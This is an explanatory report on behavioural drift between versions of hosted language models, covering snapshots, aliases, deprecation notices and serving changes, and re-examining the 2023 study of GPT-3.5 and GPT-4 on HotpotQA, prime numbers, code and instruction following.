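# Behavioural drift between snapshots of a hosted language model, and the reproducibility of evaluations

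## Hosted models, dated snapshots and the kinds of change

A hosted language model runs on its provider's machines. Users send it text over the internet and get text back, but they cannot download it. OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. A program reaches such a model through an endpoint, which is an address together with a model name, and the provider decides which model responds. The provider can assign the name to a newer model, change the software around the model, or withdraw the model. Behavioural drift is a systematic difference in how successive versions of a hosted model answer the same inputs, whether the answers improve or get worse.

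Suppose that a researcher tested `gpt-3.5-turbo` on 500 questions in January 2024, published the score, and ran the same script on the same questions a year later. The second score would almost certainly differ from the first. OpenAI put a different model behind that name in February 2024, so the researcher would have compared two models without realising it. Because the questions, code and model name had not changed, the researcher might suspect a mistake in the script or a decline in the model instead. Some of the difference might also be noise, since a hosted model seldom gives exactly the same 500 answers twice.

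### Snapshots and aliases

The researcher in this example used an alias, an undated name that the provider can point at a newer model at any time. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider promises to keep fixed. OpenAI explains on its *GPT-6 Astra* model page that snapshots let customers lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent. Much of the early evidence about drift comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a small chat model. Its alias was `gpt-3.5-turbo`, and its snapshots had names such as `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, in which the four digits give the month and day.

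OpenAI's notices to users of its API (the interface through which programs query its hosted models) give a fairly exact history of that model. The first snapshot, 0301, dates from March 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced 0613 and gave customers two weeks' notice that the alias would move to it. In November 2023 OpenAI released 1106 and planned to move the alias again on 11 December, but it cancelled the move and the alias stayed on 0613 until the following year. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) scheduled the launch of 0125 for the next week and the alias change for two weeks after the launch, which puts the move in mid-February. The shutdown dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models.

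| Snapshot | Announced | Alias pointed at it | Listed shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | until 27 June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| 0613 | 13 June 2023 | 27 June 2023 to mid-February 2024 | 13 September 2024 |
| 1106 | 6 November 2023 | never | 28 September 2026 |
| 0125 | 25 January 2024 | from mid-February 2024 | 23 October 2026 |

The retirement dates changed more than the table shows. OpenAI first told developers that it would retire 0301 in September 2023, then extended this to at least June 2024 after customers objected, and later listed it for September 2024. The company scheduled the alias to shut down together with 0125, so that old scripts would fail outright rather than switch to a successor. A later list of upcoming shutdowns, updated to 10 November 2026, contains no GPT-3.5 model. Nobody can now repeat the 2023 comparisons through OpenAI's ordinary service.

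One cell of the table is open to dispute. A participant in *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, claimed that before late June 2023 `gpt-3.5-turbo` was a live model that OpenAI kept updating, rather than a pointer, and that it had already diverged from 0301. The participant offered no measurements, and OpenAI described the June release as the first update to these models, which contradicts the claim. The dispute is still a reason to trust a test that queried 0301 by name more than one that queried the alias that spring.

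By late 2026, the presence or absence of a date in a model's name no longer reliably showed whether the model was fixed. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation. Its *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` points to the newest version. The name belongs to a single snapshot, and an updated model gets a new name. Anthropic did offer true aliases for some earlier models, including `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which was a pointer rather than the name of a snapshot. OpenAI has also moved away from dated names. The only snapshot it lists for GPT-6 Astra is `gpt-6-astra`, and in a user's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, GPT-5.5 still has a dated name but GPT-5.6 does not.

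Conversely, a dated name can lead to a different model. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in April 2025, and on 6 May it pointed that name at a newer preview. By 26 June the March and May names both led to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. A researcher who had recorded the full dated name in April would have got a different model in May, with no error message. Google announced the redirection in its changelog. Under the definition used here, such a name was never a snapshot, because Google had not committed to keeping it fixed.

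### How long a snapshot lasts

A snapshot can be used to repeat a measurement only while the provider still serves it, and the three large providers differ in how much warning they give before withdrawing one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as those tuned for coding. It may withdraw a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to shorten notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. Customers can sometimes keep a model past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

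In practice the notice varies. Users of `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` had a year's notice and users of 0125 had six months. But on 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half of what the general rule seems to require, and the list gives no reason. The records also contain errors. OpenAI's July 2026 list included `gpt-4-1106-preview` both among the models already shut down in March and among those due to shut down in October.

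Anthropic's minimum is shorter. *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and the notice it gives tends to be close to that. It announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, a snapshot from September 2025, and did so on 30 November. For most current models it also publishes an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release; for Claude Fable 5.2 this is 9 November 2027. These dates apply only on the platforms Anthropic runs, and Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but it acknowledges that until then researchers lose access to them for comparative studies.

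The shutdown dates Google lists for the Gemini API are the earliest possible ones, and it announces the exact dates later, according to a Google notice quoted in a Hacker News thread by mijoharas. Google's separate cloud platform has its own schedule. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reported finding no shutdown date for that model in one set of Google's documents and 20 October 2026 in the other. Google gave about three and a half months' notice for the stable Gemini 2.0 Flash, but eleven days for the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in early 2026.

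What happens to requests after a model is retired matters more to a researcher than the length of the notice. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, and Google's *Model versions* states that requests to retired models on the cloud platform typically return an error too. But when Google shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview on the Gemini API, it redirected the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may be about to do something similar on a larger scale. *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, from the aggregator Releasebot, summarises a Google notice of 1 December 2026 as announcing "automatic routing" for Gemini 2.5 models. If a name is redirected instead of returning an error, an evaluation keeps producing scores, and the researcher may not notice that the old model is gone.

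### What can change behind a name

A hosted service has several layers, and a provider can change most of them separately, although this report has so far treated everything behind the name as one object, "the model".

The innermost layer is the weights, the numbers that training produces and the model uses to compute its answers. New weights make a new model in the ordinary sense, and this is the layer that providers most clearly promise not to change. The next layer is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The provider writes it in a consumer product such as ChatGPT. A program that calls an endpoint normally supplies its own, but the provider could add text that the user never sees. The forum participant who doubted the history of the GPT-3.5 alias also complained that OpenAI had at one point padded inputs to 0301 with extra tokens (words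 or pieces of words), and that the snapshot never again gave the same answers. This anecdote is untested, but it illustrates a change that could leave both the weights and the name the same.

Default settings are easier to document. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-5 defaulted to medium effort, that GPT-5.1 defaulted to none from its release in November 2025, and that GPT-5.5 returned to medium in April 2026. A script that omits the setting and changes only the model name would therefore test GPT-5 with reasoning, GPT-5.1 without it, and GPT-5.5 with it again. Part of any difference in score would come from the default rather than the weights.

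Providers sometimes stop letting users change a setting. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and researchers have long set it to zero to make answers more repeatable. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value. An old evaluation script that sets the temperature may need editing before it will run, and the edited script is not quite the same test as the original.

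A provider can also change the serving software or the hardware it runs on, which sometimes affects the model's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster and stated that the weights had not changed. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models handled image input. The model names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Results from image tests run during those three days reflect the fault as well as the models' abilities.

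The remaining layer is routing, the rules that decide which machine, and in some services which model, receives a request. Anthropic says that its request router, safety classifiers (separate filters that screen for harmful content) and sampling logic (the code that picks each token) can change while a model's name and weights stay fixed. It adds that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour, and that they are the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to act differently. In November 2026, Anthropic also noted in its *Claude Platform release notes* that text from three models already on the market carries a watermark, a hidden mark identifying it as machine-made. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when a request changes the temperature, which suggests that it is added when the software picks tokens.

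### Four cases that look alike

When a score moves, users tend to report that "the model changed". That phrase covers four different situations, and they call for different responses.

The simplest kind of change is a new dated snapshot. OpenAI released the 0613 snapshot and kept 0301 available for over a year afterwards. Users who requested 0301 by name still got it, and anyone could compare the two by sending them the same questions on the same day.

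When a provider moves an alias, users get a different model without changing anything themselves. Programs that used `gpt-3.5-turbo` were due to switch from 0301 to 0613 on 27 June 2023. Providers usually announce these moves and often keep the older snapshot available. When OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini` in January 2026, it told customers which dated name to use if they wanted the previous version. Some aliases are meant to move. OpenAI's `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, although OpenAI confusingly calls it a snapshot. It appeared in May 2026 and was updated as recently as 24 November.

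An unannounced change is a change to what an endpoint serves that the provider does not tell users about. It appears in no changelog, so the evidence has to come from outside measurement or a later admission by the provider. The image repair of September 2026 does not count, since OpenAI disclosed it, but it shows that results can change while a model's name stays the same. If OpenAI had not disclosed the repair, users would have seen only that their scores on images had gone up.

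Run-to-run variation involves no change. The same model can give different answers to the same input because of random sampling and small differences in computation, so a score on a few hundred questions will vary between runs. This variation is easy to mistake for any of the other three kinds, especially if the evaluation was run only once on each date.

A dated name should rule out both a moved alias and new weights under the old name. Any further protection depends on what the provider promises. In July 2023 OpenAI conceded that a new version might do worse at some tasks, offered pinned snapshots as the remedy, and promised not to make changes to them "that impact the outputs". Taken literally, this excludes unannounced changes in every layer. Anthropic's current promise is narrower and perhaps more realistic, since it keeps the weights and configuration fixed but allows the serving infrastructure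 to change. Results can still vary from run to run under any name, dated or not.

### HotpotQA and two ways of posing its questions

To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs a task that stays fixed even if the endpoint changes. Studies of drift have repeatedly used HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions that Zhilin Yang and colleagues published in 2018. Answering each question requires facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. A question in this style is "In which city was the director of the film *Jaws* born?" The article on the film names Steven Spielberg as the director, and the article on Spielberg gives his birthplace as Cincinnati.

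The usual score is exact match, the share of questions on which the final answer is the same string as the reference answer. Scoring programs commonly ignore capitals, punctuation and words like "the", but few other differences. If the reference is "Cincinnati", then "Cincinnati, Ohio" scores zero, and so does "Spielberg was born in Cincinnati". Exact match is easy to compute and does not depend on a grader's opinion, but a model whose answers become wordier can lose points on questions it still gets right.

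In chain-of-thought prompting, the researcher asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, either by showing it worked examples or by telling it to think step by step. For the question about *Jaws*, the model would write that Spielberg directed the film and was born in Cincinnati, so the answer is Cincinnati. The model doesn't look anything up, so every fact has to come from its training.

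ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the model access to Wikipedia through a loop of thought, action and observation. The model first writes a thought, such as that it needs to know who directed *Jaws*, and then an action in a set form, such as `Search[Jaws (film)]`. An ordinary program fetches the start of the article and adds it to the text as an observation. The model then writes that it needs Spielberg's birthplace, followed by `Search[Steven Spielberg]`. After the second observation it writes `Finish[Cincinnati]`, and the program returns the bracketed text as the final answer.

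A program of this kind, which repeatedly calls a model and carries out the commands in its text, is an agent pipeline. It depends on the model's wording each time it calls the model. If the model writes that it would like to look up Steven Spielberg but leaves out the bracketed command, a simple program finds nothing to carry out. The run may then end without an answer, which counts as wrong under exact match. The drop in GPT-3.5's HotpotQA score between March and June 2023 occurred in a pipeline of this type.

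## HotpotQA and other fixed tasks, March to June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of behavioural drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In a pipeline that searched Wikipedia, GPT-3.5's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 22.8 to 14.0 per cent, while GPT-4's rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent. GPT-4's March score is implausibly low as a measure of how many questions it could answer, and the explanation for it also affects how to interpret GPT-3.5's fall.

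### The design of the study

When Chen and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's API offered two main versions of each model, one from March 2023 and one from June. For GPT-3.5 these were the snapshots 0301 and 0613. The researchers gave both versions the same inputs, set the temperature to 0.1 to remove most of the randomness, and left the system prompt at its default. If OpenAI's default differed between the two versions, that difference became part of the comparison.

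Each of the eight tasks had one main measure. This was accuracy for mathematics problems and a medical exam, exact match for HotpotQA and a set of visual puzzles, and how often the model answered directly for opinion questions and sensitive questions. On every task, the researchers also recorded the length of the output in characters and the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which the two versions give different final answers, right or wrong. The mismatch rate can reveal changes that don't affect the score. If a new version corrects 50 errors and makes 50 new ones, its score stays the same, but at least 100 answers have changed.

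Chen and colleagues chose eight tasks that other researchers often used and that were fairly easy to grade objectively. They wanted to show that large drift can occur on simple tasks, not to assess either model fully, so the results do not indicate how much the score on a typical task changed that spring.

The abstract of the first version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, dated 18 July 2023, mentions only four kinds of task, and HotpotQA is not among them. The second version, dated 1 August, added the HotpotQA test, the opinion survey and the medical exam. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the paper the following year (Price, 2024, *Journal Article*). The percentages here come from the paper's charts, which conflict with its text in several places.

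### How the agent answered a question

For HotpotQA, the researchers used a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building programs around language models. They kept its default settings and changed only the model. They chose LangChain partly because its components come with prompts its developers have already tuned, and many users depend on those prompts continuing to work. The agent attempted 7,405 questions, the number in HotpotQA's development set, which researchers usually use for testing.

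The agent runs the ReAct loop on Wikipedia. According to LangChain's published source code, the program inserts the question into a fixed prompt and asks the model to continue from the word "Thought:". The program stops the model if it starts to write an observation, because the model could otherwise invent search results. The model can use `Search`, which returns the first paragraph of an article, and `Lookup`, which returns a later paragraph of the same article that contains a given phrase.

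LangChain's *ReAct*, a demonstration of this agent, uses `text-davinci-002`, an older OpenAI model that continues a text rather than replying in a conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are chat models, and a prompt that works well for the older kind of model may not suit them.

### The parser failure behind GPT-4's March score

A short piece of code called a parser extracts the command from the model's text. LangChain's parser checks whether the last line begins with `Action: `. If it does not, the parser raises an error consisting of the words "Could not parse LLM Output" and everything the model wrote. If it does, the parser looks for a name followed by text in square brackets, and the program treats any name other than `Finish` as a request to use a tool.

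Under this rule, a model would fail the question about the director of *Jaws* if it wrote `Action: Finish[Cincinnati]` and then added a remark on a new line. It would also fail if it wrote `Action 1: Finish[Cincinnati]`, although LangChain's own demonstration numbers its actions this way. LangChain evidently changed the format between releases, so the same model could score differently with two versions of the same agent.

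Chen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a question about whether the politicians Philip Cortez and Julian Castro are Democrats or Republicans. In March, GPT-4 correctly wrote that Castro is a member of the Democratic Party and that both men are therefore Democrats, but it wrote this as ordinary prose without a `Finish` command. The agent returned the error message, which cannot match the reference answer. In June, the parser accepted GPT-4's output, and the agent returned "Democratic".

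The paper does not report how many March answers failed in this way, but the average output length suggests that nearly all did. GPT-4's outputs averaged 157 characters in March and 30 in June. These are presumably the lengths of what the agent returned at the end of each run, since a single thought and action would usually take more than 30 characters. Most HotpotQA answers are names, dates or yes or no. The error message in the Cortez example is 133 characters long, so an average of 157 is about what one would expect if the agent returned such messages for almost every question.

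Results from an older model also make GPT-4's March score of 1.2 per cent implausible as a measure of ability. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested their original version of the method with PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, and got 27.4 per cent exact match on HotpotQA. PaLM scored 28.7 per cent when it answered directly, without reasoning or searching. GPT-4 was the stronger model and would surely have scored far higher than it did in March if the parser had accepted its answers.

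The paper's abstract nevertheless states that GPT-4 performed better in June than in March on multi-hop questions, the kind in HotpotQA. A safer conclusion is that the June snapshot wrote commands this parser could read. GPT-4 may also have become better at answering the questions, but the experiment can't show this without a usable March score.

### What GPT-3.5's fall measures

The fall in GPT-3.5's score is harder to interpret, because both of its scores are high enough to be informative. The loss of 8.8 percentage points is about 650 questions, or nearly two-fifths of the number it answered correctly in March.

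The Cortez and Castro question is again the example. In March, GPT-3.5 answered "Democratic". In June, it wrote that it could not find Castro's political affiliation and therefore could not determine the answer. The paper's text describes this as a failure to find information, but in the chart the June reply follows the words "Could not parse LLM Output", so GPT-3.5 had also stopped using the required format. The parser did not discard a correct answer, although an agent that tolerated format errors might have prompted the model to try again. The paper shows only the end of the run. GPT-3.5 may have searched for the wrong title, received an unhelpful article or overlooked the relevant sentence.

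The exact-match score does not separate the different causes of failure. Yao and colleagues examined by hand a sample of PaLM's answers that had been marked wrong, and attributed 47 per cent to faulty reasoning and 23 per cent to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29 per cent, PaLM had the right answer but worded it differently from the reference. They also found that some reference answers were out of date. Chen and colleagues published no such breakdown for GPT-3.5, so the fall in its score could reflect any mixture of weaker reasoning, poorer searches, wordier answers and more parser failures.

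GPT-3.5's average output length rose from about 104 characters in March to 134 in June. This would fit an increase in parser failures, but the same number of error messages could also have produced it if each had become longer. Even 104 characters is long for a set of names and dates, so the parser probably rejected many of GPT-3.5's answers in March as well.

Final answers changed on 97.8 per cent of questions for GPT-4 and 85.2 per cent for GPT-3.5. These rates overstate the change. GPT-3.5 was right on 22.8 per cent of questions in March and 14.0 per cent in June, so it was right at least once on at most 36.8 per cent of them. On at least 48.4 per cent of questions, therefore, it was wrong both times but in different words. Some of these answers would be two different wrong names. Others were probably pairs of error messages, which differ whenever the model's sentences differ, even if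 both sentences mean the same thing.

Chen and colleagues did not report a null test for HotpotQA, which would compare two runs of the same version to show how much of the apparent drift is noise. The omission matters little for the scores, since random variation is unlikely to shift the total by 650 questions. It matters more for the mismatch rate, because an agent calls the model several times per question, and a small difference in the first search can lead to a different article, a different second search and a different answer. Two runs of the March snapshot might have disagreed quite often. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much of the 85.2 per cent mismatch was due to the new version.

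#### Timing and the Wikipedia search

The paper does not give the dates when the researchers queried the models. They most likely ran both snapshots through the agent in the second half of July, because the description of the method refers to two versions available at the time of writing, and HotpotQA was missing from the paper on 18 July and present on 1 August. However, some tables use the heading "Eval Time" for March and June, which might mean that they tested each version in its own month. If they ran the March version months earlier, LangChain's software and the contents of Wikipedia could have changed along with the model.

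Two identical Wikipedia searches could have returned different text, even a few weeks apart, if someone had edited the article in between or if Wikipedia had suggested a different page. The copy of the search tool on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, fetches the live article every time the model requests one. LangChain's *Wikipedia* explains that the tool returns a list of similar entries if no article has the requested title. According to *Wikipedia Documentation*, the Python package that the tool uses also lets Wikipedia choose a valid title for the query by default.

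Such edits can affect performance. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, replaced the reading passages in six question-answering collections, including HotpotQA, with versions that people had edited. Across eight models, performance declined as the passages became less similar to the Wikipedia text the models had seen in training. But Wikipedia is unlikely to explain most of GPT-3.5's fall. A few weeks of editing would leave the opening paragraphs of most articles much as they were, and GPT-4's June score of 37.8 per cent shows that the search tool was broadly working during that run.

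If the two runs did take place close together, the model was the only part of the pipeline that the researchers deliberately changed. A user of this agent who switched from 0301 to 0613 would then have received fewer correct answers. This does not show that GPT-3.5 knew less or reasoned worse in June, because the experiment measured the model, the prompt, the parser and the search tool together. GPT-4's results show that a change in how a model formats its text can move the score by more than 36 points.

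A new run can no longer settle the matter, because OpenAI has retired the snapshots. Chen and colleagues released both versions' responses, which could still settle it at least in part, since anyone can count the error messages in each set and check how many contain the right answer. The agent is also obsolete. LangChain's *DocstoreExplorer* marks this code as deprecated and recommends a newer framework that supports tool calling, in which the model returns its commands as structured data. LangChain now keeps the old agent type in a separate package, `langchain-classic`.

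### Opinions, medical questions and visual puzzles

The other tasks did not involve an agent, which makes some of the results easier to interpret. The table compares them with HotpotQA.

| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA agent | 7,405 | Exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
| Opinion survey | 1,506 | Direct answers | 97.6% to 22.1% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
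| Medical exam | 340 | Accuracy | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact match | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |

The opinion survey, OpinionQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. One is whether the United States will be more or less important in the world in 30 years. In March, GPT-4 chose "less important". In June, it replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-4's response rate on the survey fell by about 75 percentage points, from 97.6 to 22.1 per cent, although another chart in the paper gives the June figure as 23.4 per cent.

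GPT-3.5 continued to answer almost every question, but about 27 per cent of its answers changed between the March and June versions. This is the only result in the study for which the researchers also measured how much answers varied between runs of the same version. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8 per cent of answers, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0 per cent. The change between versions was about four times the larger of these rates.

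Questions that GPT-3.5 did not answer directly also cannot account for most of the 27 per cent of answers that changed. It gave no direct answer to 5.7 per cent of the questions in March and 3.3 per cent in June. Even if there was no overlap between these questions, they would explain only 9 of the 27 points. GPT-3.5 therefore picked different options in March and June on at least 18 per cent of the survey. The survey is better evidence than HotpotQA that the model's answers had changed, because it needed no search tool or command parser and the researchers measured the noise. It is not evidence that GPT-3.5 got better or worse, since opinion questions have no correct answers.

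The medical exam used questions from the USMLE, which doctors must pass to practise in the United States. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.5 points according to the chart, or slightly less according to the text. GPT-3.5's accuracy barely changed. The chart shows a gain of 0.4 points and the text reports a loss of 0.8, but each is a difference of at most three questions. Neither March percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 340, so the researchers may have scored slightly fewer questions for that version.

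Individual answers changed much more than the scores did. The mismatch rate, the share of exam answers that changed between versions, was 12.2 per cent for GPT-4 and 27.9 per cent, or about 95 questions, for GPT-3.5. Some of those changes were negative flips, questions that the older version answered correctly and the newer one got wrong. The number of negative flips was not published, but because GPT-3.5's score stayed nearly constant, it could have had up to 47, offset by a similar number of corrections. In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 gave longer reasoning in June and reached the wrong answer. The researchers reported no repeated runs for the exam, so an unknown part of the 27.9 per cent is noise.

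Both models' scores on the visual puzzles rose a little. The puzzles come from ARC, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chen and colleagues wrote each grid as a table of numbers so that a text model could read it, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole output grid was right. GPT-4 solved 12 more puzzles in June than in March, and GPT-3.5 solved 16 more, but the paper shows one puzzle that GPT-4 solved in March and got wrong in June.

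The paper gives contradictory figures for how many ARC outputs changed. According to its text, the two versions produced identical output on more than 90 per cent of the puzzles, but according to the chart caption, more than 60 per cent of outputs changed. The final scores in the text, 27.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 12.2 per cent for GPT-3.5, also differ from those in the chart. Scores rose under either set of numbers, but the ARC results are poor evidence of how many individual answers changed.

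On 100 sensitive questions, such as a request for ways to make money illegally, GPT-4 gave 21 direct answers in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 gave 2 in March and 8 in June.

Between March and June, GPT-4's measure fell on six of the eight tasks and rose on two, counting the two mathematics tasks and a test of code generation. GPT-3.5's rose on six and fell on two, and the two models moved in opposite directions on six tasks. These results do not support a general claim that OpenAI's models got worse. A higher number is also not always an improvement, since a model that answers fewer requests for illegal advice is usually doing what its developer wants. GPT-3.5's two falls were on the HotpotQA agent and on code generation. In both tasks, a program had to carry out what the model wrote, and stray text around a correct answer could cause a failure.

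## Whether the falls show lost ability or changed habits

In the first version of Chen and colleagues' study, GPT-4 recognised 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers as prime in March and 2.4 per cent in June. This result drew most of the attention. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some users saw it as proof of their impression that GPT-4 had become less useful, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

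In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that the study had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. The same distinction applies to GPT-3.5's fall on HotpotQA.

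### Five hundred primes and no composites

Chen and colleagues asked the models whether numbers were prime, but every number they used was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, which are divisible by something other than 1 and themselves. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime, while the June version called nearly everything composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing, and that only the default guess had changed.

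The revised paper used a new set of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The table compares GPT-4's scores with those of two imaginary models that each give the same answer every time.

| Model | 500 primes | 1,000 numbers, half prime |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answers "composite" | 0% | 50% |
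| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% |

GPT-4's June scores are close to those of a model that always answers "composite", as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued. But their account does not fit the March score on the balanced set. Half the numbers in that set are prime, so the overall score is the average of the scores on primes and composites. To reach 84.0 per cent in March, GPT-4 must have got at least 68 per cent of the composites right, even if it got every prime right, whereas a model that always guessed "prime" would have got no composites right. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5 in June was right on at least 52.4 per cent of each kind.

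The conflict probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any product with a factor below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5 per cent of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, pass that filter. Chen and colleagues included easier composites, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. In March, GPT-4 may have been able to spot small factors but not large ones. That would be a limited but real ability, and GPT-4 showed little sign of it in June under the same prompt.

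The two sides also disagreed about whether GPT-4 was doing the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a March response in which GPT-4 listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and simply asserted that none worked. The appendix of the revised paper contains more detailed responses, including a second run on 19,997 in which GPT-4 wrote out the divisions. For 2,647 it gave twelve quotients, eleven of them correct to three decimal places. For 4,323 it wrongly wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder" and called the number prime. These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that GPT-4 sometimes carried out the procedure and sometimes only appeared to.

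### The reasoning that GPT-4 stopped writing

The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". GPT-4's average answer fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June, the length of "[No]", because it had stopped writing out any reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this, but thought it mattered little because GPT-4 did not properly test for factors even when it wrote out its reasoning.

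Chen and colleagues also asked the questions without the step-by-step instruction, and added a second mathematics task, counting the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 gives 1 + 81 = 82, then 64 + 4 = 68, then 36 + 64 = 100, and then 1.

| Task | Model and version | Direct answer | Step by step | Gain in points |
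|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| Primes | GPT-4, June | about 51% | 51.1% | about 0 |
| Primes | GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| Primes | GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4, March | 27.0% | 83.6% | +56.6 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4, June | 32.0% | 35.2% | +3.2 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5, March | 32.2% | 30.6% | −1.6 |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5, June | 27.6% | 48.2% | +20.6 |

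When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, GPT-4's score fell by about 9 points on primes and rose by 5 on happy numbers. The larger falls, of 33 and 48 points, occurred only when the prompt asked for reasoning, which GPT-4 wrote out in March but not in June. Most of the decline therefore came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to the instruction. The experiment does not show how well the June version would have done if a different prompt had made it reason.

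The happy-number results also count against the view that GPT-4 had only been guessing. In June, it usually answered that the interval contained exactly one happy number, and it scored 35.2 per cent. A fixed guess could not have come close to the March score of 83.6 per cent, so GPT-4 must have been doing the calculation in March, at least much of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the first version of the paper, which did not include this task.

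GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Step-by-step prompting did not help it in March, but in June the same prompting raised its scores by 16 points on primes and 21 on happy numbers. A general decline in reasoning therefore probably does not explain its lower June score on HotpotQA, although reasoning about numbers and searching Wikipedia are different skills.

### Code that failed because of formatting marks

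Chen and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 coding responses twice, once as written and once after cleaning. They took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, told the models to write only code, and submitted the output to the site's automatic judge. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. GPT-3.5's share fell from 22 to 2 per cent.

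By June, the models had started putting three backticks (```) before and after their code. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but the judge treated them as part of the program and rejected it. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. The revised paper checked this by removing everything that was not code. With this change, GPT-4's score rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June, and GPT-3.5's rose from 46 to 48 per cent.

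This is the study's clearest case of a fall that did not reflect lost ability. GPT-4 solved only nine more of the 50 problems, which is weaker evidence that it had become better at programming. The fall still affected anyone whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, because in June GPT-4 usually added other text even though the prompt had asked for code alone.

### Whether GPT-4 had stopped following instructions

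Chen and colleagues proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this partly explained the other changes. Because existing benchmarks also measure knowledge and skill, the researchers built tests that required little more than following an instruction. In one test, they used the abstracts of 200 recent papers and told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June.

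That collapse looks less serious because GPT-4 did put its answer in brackets in June, but it consistently capitalised the first letter, which the scoring counted as a failure. A program that ignored capitals would have been affected little, if at all. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when it replied to sensitive questions, and its compliance fell from 74 to 19 per cent. This is better evidence, but GPT-4 also refused more of these questions in June, and because refusals often contain an apology, the two changes are hard to separate.

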